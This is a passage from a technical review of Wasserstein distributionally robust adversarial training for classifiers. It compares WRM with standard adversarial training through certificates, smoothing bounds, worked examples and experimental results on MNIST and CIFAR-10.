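The corresponding lower bound comes from an attack in which, at each data point, the adversary moves a share $(\varepsilon/t)^p$ of the mass to the worst place within a distance $t\ge\varepsilon$ and leaves the rest where it is. This stays within a budget of $\varepsilon^p$ for any $t$, so the adversary can choose the best $t$ for each point separately. The gain at a point is then the least star-shaped majorant of its growth curve, which is the smallest function above the curve whose graph lies on or above the line segment from the origin to each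 point on the graph. The bound is generally not exact because this adversary uses the same budget at every data point and splits the mass only between the original location and one other.

The upper bound has a simple relationship with the dual. As in the duality proof, straight lines whose slopes are penalties trace out the concave curve, so

$$H(\rho)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\max_i\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)-\ell(\theta;z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

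The exact worst-case increase has an average over data points where this formula has a maximum. The concave certificate therefore can't be tighter than an exact dual certificate with the best penalty. The two agree when all the data points have the same growth curve, as in the logistic example, where all the data lie at one point:

| Quantity at radius 0.5, order 2 | Value | Upper bound on the worst case? |
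|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 1.049 | yes |
| Dual certificate at penalty 0.6 | 0.203 | yes |
| Concave certificate from the exact growth curve | 0.142 | yes, and exact here |
| Lower bound from the star-shaped majorant | 0.132 | no |
| First-order estimate from the gradient norm | 0.096 | no |

The exact growth curve is often intractable for a deep network, since computing it means finding the worst perturbation at every distance. Chu therefore relaxes it to an "adversarial score". A layer's score $F(t)$ is a non-decreasing concave function that bounds how far the layer's output can move when its input moves by $t$, wherever the input is. If the first layer has score $F_1$ and the second has score $F_2$, the two layers together have score $F_2(F_1(t))$. A similar rule covers products, which occur in attention layers.

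| Layer or loss | Score at distance $t$ | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, ReLU or cross-entropy with constant $k$ | $kt$ | $kt$ |
| Hyperbolic tangent, maximum norm | $2\tanh(t/2)$ | $t$ |
| Normalisation of $n$ units with stabilising constant $c$, Euclidean norm | $t/\sqrt{t^2/(4n)+c}$ | $t/\sqrt c$ |
| Square root of the absolute error | $\sqrt t$ | none |

Suppose a network multiplies its input by 10, applies a hyperbolic tangent and multiplies by 10 again. Moving the input a distance $t$ changes the output by at most $20\tanh(5t)$, and the Lipschitz bound on that change is $100t$. The two are close at $t = 0.1$, where they are about 9.2 and 10, but at $t = 1$ they are about 20 and 100.

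For a plain ReLU classifier with cross-entropy, the score is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants (first row of the table), so the method does not improve on the Lipschitz bound. The same is true of ELUs, which have slope 1 for all positive inputs, so the score would not tighten the bound for Sinha and colleagues' MNIST network. Saturation also matters less in wide layers under the Euclidean norm, because a perturbation can spread over many units and keep each one in its steep range. For 1,024 hyperbolic tangent units, the score at a distance of 2 is within 0.1% of the Lipschitz bound. The score also bounds the worst case at order 1, so it doesn't benefit from the heavier penalty on long moves at order 2.

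Chu tested the score on a regression task, predicting travel time to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 random points in the road network. The model had two layers of 16 hyperbolic tangent units. For radii up to 0.001, the plots show that the score was well below the Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less during training than the first-order estimate. All three numbers rose as the training loss fell, which suggests that the better-fitting models were also more sensitive. The adversary could change travel times as well as coordinates, and using the whole perturbation budget on travel times would allow an average change of 10 units. The result is therefore only indirectly relevant to classifiers whose labels stay fixed. Chu also compared the three numbers only with one another, not with the loss under an attack, so the experiment doesn't measure how tight the score is.

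In a second experiment, Chu trained convolutional networks of varying width, depth and input size on 1,000 MNIST images against one-step attacks. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply as the networks became wider or deeper. This supports a separate theoretical claim about generalisation, but it doesn't test the certificate on an image classifier.

### Certificates for each input's label

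The bounds so far limit an average loss. A certificate for an individual label need only show that the correct logit remains the largest, which can be much easier. For the logistic classifier, $f$ is linear, so Singla and Feizi's method certifies every input up to the true distance of 1.5. The WRM surrogate at penalty 0.6 certifies the same inputs only up to 1.03, because it depends on the curvature of the loss.

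Lipschitz-constrained networks get such certificates by construction. Their layers cannot stretch distances, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the Euclidean norm, the difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt2$ per unit of distance. If the correct logit leads every other logit by $g$, no perturbation smaller than $g/\sqrt2$ can change the label. Computing this bound takes a single evaluation of the network and no search. However, the network can't increase its lead by scaling up its weights, so training has to separate the classes within a fixed slope. These networks also have a useful distributional certificate. Their cross-entropy has slope at most $\sqrt2$, so a distributional adversary of radius 0.1 can raise the average loss by at most 0.14.

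Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input, works with any base classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the input by $t$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most the total variation distance between the two noise distributions, which is

$$\psi(t)=2\Phi\Big(\frac{t}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If 90% of the noisy copies get the correct label, that share stays above one half for moves up to about $1.05\sigma$. A sharper argument, which uses the exact shape of the worst possible decision region, extends this to $1.28\sigma$. The network's curvature and slope don't matter, so the method suits large networks, but Singla and Feizi point out that certifying with a probability close to 1 often takes a large number of noisy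 copies.

A list of certified radii also gives a bound against the distributional adversary. Let $r_i$ be the certified radius of input $i$, or zero if the classifier gets it wrong or the method certifies nothing. Causing an error at input $i$ takes at least $r_i^2$ of transport cost per unit of mass, so the duality argument for the classification error gives

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\gamma r_i^2)\Big\}.$$

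Suppose 10% of the inputs have radius 0, 40% have radius 0.5 and 50% have radius 1. A pointwise adversary with radius 0.3 can cause at most 10% error. The distributional adversary has a budget of $0.3^2=0.09$, enough to move $0.09/0.5^2=36\%$ of the mass past a radius of 0.5, so it can cause at most $10\%+36\%=46\%$ error. This bound doesn't require converting cross-entropy to error or assuming anything about the curvature of the loss. Its tightness depends on how close the certified radii are to the true distances.

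### Certifying accuracy with added noise

Smoothing doesn't need many noisy copies of each input if only overall accuracy matters. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove that when a classifier adds noise to its input once and returns the resulting prediction, shifting the data distribution by an order-1 Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$ changes its accuracy by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

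The proof resembles that of the concave certificate. At any single input, a move of length $t$ changes the probability of a correct prediction by at most $\psi(t)$. Because $\psi$ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average change by $\psi$ of the average move length. The noise makes $\psi$ a known function for any network, so there is no need to find an inner maximum or estimate a Lipschitz constant, which reportedly becomes extremely large for deep networks. The attacker must choose an input before the classifier draws its noise.

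More noise slows the loss of certified accuracy but lowers the starting accuracy. For the logistic classifier, whose decision boundary is 1.5 from the data, the numbers at a radius of 0.5 are:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy without an attack | Largest possible drop | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 38.3% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 93.3% | 19.7% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 77.3% | 9.9% | 67.4% |

Without noise, an order-1 adversary can move a third of the mass across the boundary, leaving an accuracy of 66.7%. The noisy classifier with $\sigma=1$ is provably more accurate than that. But its bound is the same at order 2, where the classifier without noise would still have 89% accuracy, so the bound can be quite loose against the adversary that WRM considers.

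Kumar and colleagues tested the bound on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network. For comparison, they attacked an undefended network but skipped the images that needed the largest perturbations, as a distributional adversary would to save its budget. The noisy classifier's certified accuracy was well above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack. This shows that the guarantee is far from trivial, though an undefended network is a weak baseline.

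The certificate can also use distances other than those between pixel values. A change in lighting can alter every pixel and so produce a large Euclidean distance between images that look much the same to a person. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure distance by the size of a colour shift, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors. They add the noise to those factors instead of to the pixels. In one variant, the classifier keeps a randomly chosen colour channel, and the certified accuracy is 87.1% however large the colour shift. Computing a certificate for such image transformations took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. The label of a given image may still change from one noise draw to the next.

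## How does the penalised objective differ from that of standard adversarial training?

Anyone can compute a certificate for a finished classifier, however it was trained, so certificates alone don't settle which objective to train on. Standard adversarial training and WRM both perturb each input and then update the weights at the perturbed point, but they limit the perturbation in different ways. For an input $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and the squared Euclidean cost, the inner problems are

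$$\max_{\|x-x_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x,y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_x\big\{\ell(\theta;x,y_i)-\gamma\|x-x_i\|_2^2\big\}.$$

Standard adversarial training sets the same hard limit on how far each input can move. The penalised objective replaces this limit with a penalty on movement, applied at the same rate to every input.

At a maximiser of the penalised problem, the loss gradient $g$ equals the gradient of the penalty, so the input has moved a distance of $\|g\|_2/(2\gamma)$. Standard adversarial training instead maximises the loss within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If the maximiser lies on the boundary of the ball, the same condition holds with a Lagrange multiplier of $\gamma_i=\|g\|_2/(2\varepsilon)$, which varies between inputs. WRM uses the same $\gamma$ for every input and lets the distance vary.

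### Two inputs with different slopes

Suppose the data set has two inputs, and the loss is linear with slope 1 around the first and slope 3 around the second. The pointwise adversary with radius 1 moves each input by 1 and raises the average loss by $(1+3)/2=2$.

The implicit Lagrange multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, so a small increase in transport cost raises the loss three times as much at the second input as at the first. An adversary with a shared budget would move some of it to the second input until the two multipliers were equal. With the squared cost, this happens when the distances are proportional to the slopes. Distances of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ and $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$ have a mean square of 1, so they use the whole budget $\rho=1$. They raise the average loss by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, and the common multiplier is $\gamma=\sqrt5/2\approx1.12$.

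For linear losses at any finite order $p>1$, Staib and Jegelka allocate distance in proportion to the slope raised to the power $1/(p-1)$. The table applies their rule at radius 1 and adds the orders $p=1$ and $p=\infty$.

| Order $p$ | Distance, slope 1 | Distance, slope 3 | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 2.08 |
| 7 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 2.04 |
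| $\infty$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The advantage of a shared budget can be much larger when few inputs are vulnerable. If 1% of the inputs have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, the pointwise adversary raises the average loss by $0.01\varepsilon$. The order-2 adversary moves only the vulnerable inputs, each by $10\varepsilon$, and raises the average loss by $0.1\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest change that a person would overlook, a change of $10\varepsilon$ may well be visible, and the assumption that the label stays the same becomes questionable for those inputs.

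### Standard adversarial training as the order-infinity case

The pointwise adversary in the last row of the table is the limiting case as the order $p$ of the transport cost goes to infinity. At order $p$, the transport cost is the distance $t$ raised to the power $p$. If we scale the penalty so that it is $a$ for a move of length $\varepsilon$, it is $a(t/\varepsilon)^p$ for a move of length $t$. At order 2, the penalties for moves of $0.9\varepsilon$ and $1.1\varepsilon$ are $0.81a$ and $1.21a$. At order 100, they are about $0.00003a$ and $14{,}000a$. In the limit, moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ have no penalty and longer ones are impossible.

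Standard adversarial training is also a penalised method, with a transport cost that is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it. With that cost, the robust surrogate at any positive $\gamma$ is the maximum loss in the ball. Chu proves the order-infinity equivalence for very general costs, although the radius may have to grow by an arbitrarily small amount. Bai and colleagues describe an extension by Bui and co-workers that brings several variants of adversarial training into the same framework.

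This view explains why the two inner problems differ in difficulty. The squared distance subtracts curvature from the loss everywhere, which can leave a single peak, whereas a cost that is zero throughout the ball leaves every bump there unchanged.

### Which inputs training concentrates on

With cross-entropy, the loss is usually steepest where the classifier is wrong and flattest where it is confidently right. The logistic classifier from the earlier sections, with weight norm 2, illustrates this on three inputs, at margins 3 (confidently right), 0 (on the decision boundary) and $-3$ (confidently wrong). At $\gamma=1$ the inner problem is strongly concave, and the penalised attack moves the inputs a root-mean-square distance of 0.75. The table compares this attack with a pointwise one of radius 0.75. The update weight is the size of the slope $1/(1+e^m)$ at the perturbed input, where $m$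 is the margin there, and it determines how strongly the input affects the gradient step on the weights.

| Margin | Distance, WRM | Distance, pointwise | Update weight, no attack | Update weight, WRM | Update weight, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| $-3$ | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

WRM barely moves the confidently correct input, which influences training about as much as it would without an attack. Standard adversarial training pushes this input halfway to the boundary and more than triples its influence. Standard adversarial training provides the more relevant training signal here if the aim is to keep such inputs correct under a fixed-distance attack.

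WRM also uses most of its perturbation budget on the input that is already misclassified. Perturbing that input raises the loss but can't cause another error, so an attacker who only wanted errors would leave it unchanged.

Staib and Jegelka observed how an adversary allocates a shared budget across real images. Their training method keeps the hard budget, so how far one image may move depends on how far all the others have moved, but each training step uses only a small batch. They therefore store a separate radius for every image. At each step, the adversary redistributes the batch's combined budget among its images, and the method stores the new radii. On MNIST, all the radii began at 0.1. They spread out at low orders and concentrated around 0.1 as the order increased, as the theory predicts. Fixing the penalty coefficient instead removes the need to store radii, since each image can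 then be attacked independently of the rest.

### Matching the penalty to a radius

A fair comparison of the two methods needs a radius that corresponds to the penalty. Sinha and colleagues use $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\hat\rho}$, measuring $\hat\rho$ on the training data after training with WRM. In the example with slopes 1 and 3, a penalty of 1.12 gives $\hat\rho=1$, so the radius is also 1.

This equalises the average squared distance at the end of WRM training, but at the matched radius the distributional adversary can still raise the average loss more than the pointwise adversary can. The radii also differ during training, because the pointwise radius stays fixed while WRM's effective radius changes with the network. In a reinforcement learning experiment, Sinha and colleagues could not define a matching $\varepsilon$ because the radius depended on the policy being learned, and they compared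 WRM only with ordinary training.

When the rival methods are trained against maximum-norm attacks, Sinha and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the average maximum-norm size of WRM's perturbations. This is a plain average instead of a root mean square, so it gives less weight to the inputs that move farthest. In the two-slope example, the plain average distance is 0.89. However, a Euclidean adversary tends to concentrate its changes on a few pixels, which makes their maximum norm relatively large. Results at this radius therefore compare networks trained against quite different kinds of perturbation.

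Finding the penalty for a chosen radius is harder. Staib and Jegelka point out that there is no closed formula. The small-budget formula from the section on regularisers, $G/(2\varepsilon)$, could provide a first guess, but the gradient norm $G$ changes during training, so the guess would need repeated correction.

### Projection and the maximum norm

WRM's penalty removes the need for a projection. This saves very little computation compared with standard adversarial training, where projecting an image onto a Euclidean ball only requires shortening its perturbation. It saves more compared with a hard distributional budget, which would require projecting the perturbations of the whole data set at once. Staib and Jegelka note that such projections are hard to implement on a graphics processor.

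Projection guarantees that no perturbation exceeds the radius, even if the search goes badly. A penalised search has no such limit and can move an input very far when the penalty is small. Keeping pixels between 0 and 1 still requires clipping, but this preserves strong concavity because the set of valid images is convex.

The squared maximum norm doesn't curve upwards in every direction, so no penalty guarantees strong concavity (see the section on training). Plain gradient ascent is also slow with this norm, because the penalty's gradient usually affects only the pixel with the largest change. Staib and Jegelka estimate that $k$ steps would adjust only about $k$ pixels, although the worst attack changes all of them.

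A Euclidean certificate also covers the maximum-norm adversary, but the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful. On MNIST, a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 allows a squared Euclidean distance of up to 7.84. At Sinha and colleagues' main penalty of about 0.37, the term $\gamma\rho$ alone is then 2.9, far above the $\ln2$ at which the certificate stops limiting the error.

### A multiplier on the clean loss

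Another line of work also uses a Lagrange multiplier in adversarial training, but for a different purpose. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, keep the pointwise adversary and look for the most robust classifier that still performs well on unperturbed data:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]\le b.$$

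The level $b$ is the highest acceptable clean loss, meaning the average loss without an attack. To remove the inner maximum, they introduce a number $t(x,y)$ for each example and minimise its average, subject to

$$\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\le t(x,y)\quad\text{for almost every allowed perturbation }\delta.$$

The robust loss now appears as infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation, which is why the problem is called "semi-infinite". Each constraint has its own multiplier. The Lagrangian has a finite minimum over $t$ only if the multipliers for each example add up to 1, so they form a probability density over that example's perturbations. The dual adversary samples a perturbation from this density instead of choosing a single worst one.

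A density cannot put all its mass on one point, so when the loss has a single peak, the average loss under the density can approach the maximum but not reach it. For example, if the loss equals $\delta$ for $\delta$ between 0 and 1, its maximum is 1. Its average is $2/3$ under a density proportional to the loss, and 0.9 under one proportional to the loss's excess over 0.7. In their experiments, Robey and colleagues base the sampler on a density proportional to the loss because it is easier to sample from. They draw samples using noisy gradient steps and a projection. The resulting training loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

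A separate multiplier $\nu$ enforces the limit on the clean loss. The weights take a gradient step on the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss, and then the algorithm updates

$$\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \nu+s\,[\text{clean loss}-b]\big),$$

where $s$ is a step size. With $s=0.1$ and $b=0.8$, a clean loss of 1.2 raises $\nu$ by 0.04, and a clean loss of 0.7 lowers it by 0.01. On CIFAR-10, $\nu$ rose until the classifier met the limit after several epochs and then fell, which let training concentrate on the robust loss.

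| | Penalty $\gamma$ in WRM | Multiplier $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| What it multiplies | transport cost | clean loss |
| Where it acts | the adversary's search | the update of the weights |
| Who sets it | the user, before training | the algorithm, during training |
| Effect of a larger value | smaller perturbations | same radius, more weight on clean data |
| What it controls | achieved robustness $\hat\rho$ | clean loss |

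To learn $\gamma$ for a prescribed budget, the defender would minimise over it together with the weights, because every $\gamma$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. By contrast, the multiplier $\nu$ enforces a limit on the defender, so the dual problem maximises over it.

Learning $\nu$ gives a separate guarantee for each goal, whereas fixing it in advance would control only the weighted sum. If the model class is rich enough, the loss is convex in the network's outputs, and both sample averages are close to their population values, some solution of the dual problem exceeds the clean-loss limit on new data by no more than the sampling error. But this result assumes that the inner maximisation and the minimisation over the weights are solved exactly, so it does not certify a trained network. The user still has to choose $b$. In a related experiment, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex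 Losses* (2021) set its constraint levels by trial and error to reach particular adversarial accuracies.

### Is the penalised method more principled?

Sinha and colleagues call WRM principled and its rivals heuristic, which is right for the inner problem when the penalty is large. Above the curvature threshold, the inner problem has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds it and the weight update uses the correct gradient. The pointwise problem has no comparable condition that covers every input. For example, with the loss $z^2$ and a data point at 0, it has two equally high peaks, at $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and a gradient search that starts at the data point never moves because the gradient there is zero.

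At any penalty above 1, WRM solves this example by leaving the point where it is. The problem is easier because the adversary is weaker, and standard adversarial training benefits similarly when its radius is small. If projected ascent in a Euclidean ball stops on the edge, at a point where the gradient points straight outwards and has length at least $L\varepsilon$, then the Lagrange multiplier on the ball constraint is at least $L/2$. The stopping point therefore also maximises a concave penalised problem, and no point in the ball has a higher loss. For the logistic classifier at radius 0.5, the input at margin 0 meets this condition and the one at margin 3 does not, although the search found the maximum there too.

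The advantage disappears at small penalties, where Sinha and colleagues describe WRM as a heuristic like the others. Staib and Jegelka's experiments probably fall in this range. They tried nine penalties for WRM on MNIST and kept the one that performed best, 0.001, which would satisfy the concavity condition only if the smoothness constant were below 0.002. With that penalty, completely erasing an average digit subtracts only about 0.09 from the adversary's objective, while a network given only blank images has an average loss of at least $\ln10\approx2.3$ when the ten classes are equally common. The exact adversary would therefore make the images useless. The search ran for only 15 steps, so the number and size of the steps probably limited the perturbations more than the penalty did.

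## Which method trains the more robust classifier?

When Sinha and colleagues tested WRM on small networks, it was usually more robust than standard adversarial training against small attacks and less robust against large ones. Later methods keep a distributional adversary but soften its limit on each input, let it reweight the data, or use it only to fine-tune an already robust network. On CIFAR-10, these changes have typically raised accuracy under strong pointwise attacks by a few percentage points, while extra training data has produced much larger gains.

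### Decision boundaries in the plane

Sinha and colleagues' simplest test uses points drawn from a standard normal distribution in the plane. The label depends on whether a point lies inside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$. They removed all points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, which leaves a gap between the classes and puts about 70% of the remaining points in the inner class.

They trained networks with hidden layers of four and two units by ordinary training, by WRM at $\gamma=2$, and by the fast gradient method. The fast gradient method is a one-step form of adversarial training that treats the loss as linear and moves each input a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. They set $\varepsilon$ to the square root of the robustness WRM achieved.

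WRM pushed the decision boundary farther out than the other two methods did. This lowers the worst-case average loss because most of the probability mass lies inside the boundary and an attacker will mostly push points outward. WRM's boundary was also symmetric around the origin with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. Sinha and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the lack of a guarantee for ReLU networks.

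The symmetry is good evidence for WRM, since the data have no preferred direction and a lopsided boundary must come too close to some points. The outward shift is harder to judge. A circle of radius 1.46, halfway across the gap, is at least 0.37 from every data point, so it resists all pointwise attacks smaller than 0.37. Moving the boundary farther out protects the inner class better but the outer class worse. The test also omits multi-step adversarial training, the stronger competing method.

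### MNIST with small attacks

For the MNIST comparison, Sinha and colleagues trained a network in five ways: ordinary training, the fast gradient method, an iterated version of that method, standard adversarial training, and WRM with a penalty of about 0.37. The network has three convolutional layers, with filters of 8 × 8, 6 × 6 and 5 × 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer, with ELUs throughout. The iterative methods took 15 steps per example, both in training and in the attacks. All the adversarial methods used the Euclidean norm, and Sinha and colleagues again set the radius for the other adversarial methods to match the robustness WRM achieved.

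Every network classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test images correctly, so none gave up much accuracy on them to gain robustness. The four adversarially trained networks all did better than the ordinary one under projected gradient attacks in both the Euclidean and maximum norms, and WRM did best. The trends were the same under attacks with the fast gradient method and its iterated version.

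This comparison is nearly like for like, because the architecture, number of steps, training norm and nominal radius are the same. WRM's better result is a little surprising, since standard adversarial training prepares a network for exactly the Euclidean attack used in the test. The matching rule may partly explain it. Both adversaries have the same root-mean-square distance, but WRM's can move some inputs farther than $\varepsilon$, so the network also trains on larger perturbations. Sinha and colleagues did not separate this effect from the benefit of an easier inner maximisation.

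They also measured how far a penalised attack moves the test images for each network. The average squared distances differed by orders of magnitude, and WRM's were the smallest at nearly every penalty. This test is less neutral because WRM trains against the same kind of attack. Small distances mean small input gradients, which could also indicate the uninformative gradients that caused many earlier defences to fail.

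There is some evidence that WRM's gradients remain informative. Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty until each network misclassified a given digit, then examined the resulting images. WRM's errors consistently looked reasonable to a human. For example, WRM classified its adversarial version of an 8 as a 3, while the iterated fast gradient network classified its version as a 2 and the standard adversarially trained network classified its version as a 0. A few images can't rule out a better attack, but they suggest that WRM's gradients point towards real features of other classes.

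Lowering WRM's training penalty improved robustness against a fixed penalised attack, with diminishing returns. This fits the theory, since a lower penalty also makes the inner maximisation harder to solve. At the main penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for almost all the training images, so the evidence of robustness to small attacks doesn't depend only on one search algorithm failing to find successful attacks.

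Sinha and colleagues also applied the method outside classification, to balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained one controller normally and another with adversarial changes to the next state, then altered the physics. Episodes end after 400 steps or when the pole falls too far.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
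| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The improvement is large, but without a rival adversarial method the experiment doesn't help to choose between WRM and standard adversarial training.

### Larger attacks and the maximum norm

WRM's advantage shrank when Sinha and colleagues halved the training penalty to about 0.18, a value at which strong concavity fails more often. They then compared WRM with competing models trained against maximum-norm attacks, the kind used in most work on adversarial images.

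| Norm used to train the rivals | Training budget | Result for WRM |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | small | more robust in both norms |
| Euclidean | larger | differences less apparent |
| Maximum | small | about equal |
| Maximum | larger | better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks; worse under large attacks, above all in the maximum norm |

WRM still used the squared Euclidean cost for training in all four cases. Sinha and colleagues found similar trends when they trained it with the squared maximum norm, using their heuristic for the inner search, so the difference in norm doesn't fully explain the weakness under large attacks.

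They argue that large maximum-norm attacks model real threats poorly because such attacks can make an image unreadable. That is true at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey. The argument is less convincing at 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST, because networks can still classify most images there.

In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) attacked MNIST networks at this radius. Networks trained with standard adversarial training kept 94.0% accuracy under a 200-step projected gradient attack and 88.9% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four strong attacks. They also tried WRM and reported that it "did not seem to obtain reasonable performance."

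This is unsurprising given the size of the attacks. Changing every pixel by 0.3 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, which is almost the norm of an average digit image. At Sinha and colleagues' main penalty, such a change subtracts about $0.37\times8.4^2\approx26$ from the adversary's objective. WRM's adversary would make the change only if it raised the loss by more than 26, so training at that penalty hardly ever produces perturbations this large. Lowering the penalty enough to produce them loses the strong concavity that distinguished WRM.

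The drop from 94.0% to 88.9% came from errors that AutoAttack found and 200 gradient steps missed. Sinha and colleagues' larger attacks used only 15 steps, so they may overstate robustness considerably. This matters less for small perturbations of a smooth network, where gradient search is more reliable.

### A softened ball with a learned multiplier

Bui and colleagues wanted a distributional method that could compete with the strongest forms of adversarial training. Two of these, TRADES and MART, use losses that depend on both the original input and the perturbed one. TRADES adds the cross-entropy at the original input to a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions at the two inputs. The divergence term penalises a change in the prediction even if both predictions are wrong. MART multiplies the divergence by one minus the probability of the correct label,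 which gives more weight to inputs where that probability is low. It also adds a term to the cross-entropy that penalises a high probability for the most likely wrong label.

These losses compare the perturbed input with the original, but WRM can't represent them because each of its data points contains only one input and its label. Bui and colleagues store two copies of each input. The adversary may move the first copy, but moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite transport cost, so the original input remains available for the comparison.

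Standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART are special cases of this framework. They result when the transport cost equals the distance within radius $\varepsilon$ and is infinite beyond it. Every permitted move then has a cost of at most $\varepsilon$, so an average budget of $\varepsilon$ never restricts the adversary, and the adversary becomes pointwise.

The new training method replaces the infinite cost outside the ball with a steep but finite one. For a distance $d$, the cost is

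$$\hat c(d)=\begin{cases}d & \text{if } d<\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{d-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{if } d\ge\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the ball harder. On CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon=8/255$, their recommended setting is $\tau=4/255$. An input on the edge of the ball then costs 0.031, and one that is $1/255$ farther out costs 0.281, nine times as much. As Birrell and Shen describe it, a perturbed input may leave the ball, but only if there is an especially effective adversarial example nearby.

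Each training step begins with gradient ascent from a random point in the ball. A pull from the transport cost replaces the projection. The algorithm then updates the penalty $\gamma$ according to the average cost of the batch's perturbations:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-s\,\big(\varepsilon-\text{average }\hat c\big),$$

where $s$ is a step size. If the perturbations use less than the budget, $\gamma$ falls and the next ones can go farther. If they use more, $\gamma$ rises. The weights then take a gradient step on the chosen loss.

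WRM's fixed penalty lets vulnerable inputs move farther than others, which the hard ball in projected gradient training does not. Bui and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the two methods fundamentally the same on the grounds that each attack uses only information about its own input. Learning the penalty links it to the budget, so that large perturbations in one batch restrict those in later batches.

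Tests of the method used CIFAR-10 and maximum-norm attacks of radius $8/255$. AutoAttack ran on 1,000 test images for a smaller network and on all 10,000 for WideResNet-34-10, a larger, widely used network. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack before and after softening the ball. AWP, in the last row, is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Base method | Smaller network, 1,000 images | WideResNet-34-10, all images |
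|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 42.5% → 44.8% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
| TRADES | 49.1% → 49.9% | 53.82% → 54.45% |
| MART | 48.2% → 49.1% | – |
| AWP | – | 53.91% → 54.40% |

Each pair has the same architecture, data and attack. The changes all go in the same direction, but they are small. The gain for TRADES on the smaller network is eight images out of 1,000. On the larger network, where the measurement is more reliable, the method adds 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The gains were larger under Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack, at 6.5 points for standard adversarial training, 1.5 for TRADES and 4.5 for AWP.

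Larger training perturbations do not seem to fully explain why the softened ball helps. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, 78% of the perturbed pixels lay slightly outside the original ball, and the average maximum-norm perturbation had grown from 0.031 to 0.034. To test the effect of this growth, Bui and colleagues trained standard networks with hard balls of radius 0.034 and 0.037. Averaged over six attack radii from $8/255$ to $20/255$, accuracy rose by 0.75 points with radius 0.034 and did not rise with radius 0.037, compared with a rise of 3.08 points for the softened ball.

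This control makes it unlikely that size alone explains the gain, but it is less clear that the learned budget explains it. Under the cost formula with the recommended $\tau$, a perturbation of 0.034 has a cost of about 0.2, more than six times the budget. The averages suggest that the adversary was exceeding its budget, so the benefit may come mainly from the soft edge and the changing penalty.

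The most striking results are on MNIST, where Bui and colleagues trained all networks for a radius of 0.3 and then raised the attack radius. Under projected gradient attacks at 0.4, softening the limit on perturbation size raised accuracy from 0.6% to 94.5% for TRADES, but only from 2.3% to 22.3% for standard adversarial training. A network trained with a hard limit of 0.3 is not trained to resist larger perturbations, so a fair test at 0.4 would include a TRADES network trained with a larger radius. These attacks were also weaker than AutoAttack.

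### Moving inputs and reweighting them

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, introduced the adversary, mentioned earlier, that reweights data points before moving them. If $Q$ is the reweighted distribution, the total cost of turning the data distribution $P_0$ into $P$ is

$$D^c(P\,\|\,P_0)=\inf_Q\big\{D(Q\,\|\,P_0)+W_c(P,Q)\big\},$$

where $D$ measures how much the weights have changed. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case loss at budget $\rho$ on $n$ data points is

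$$\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\gamma\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)/\gamma}\Big)\Big\}.$$

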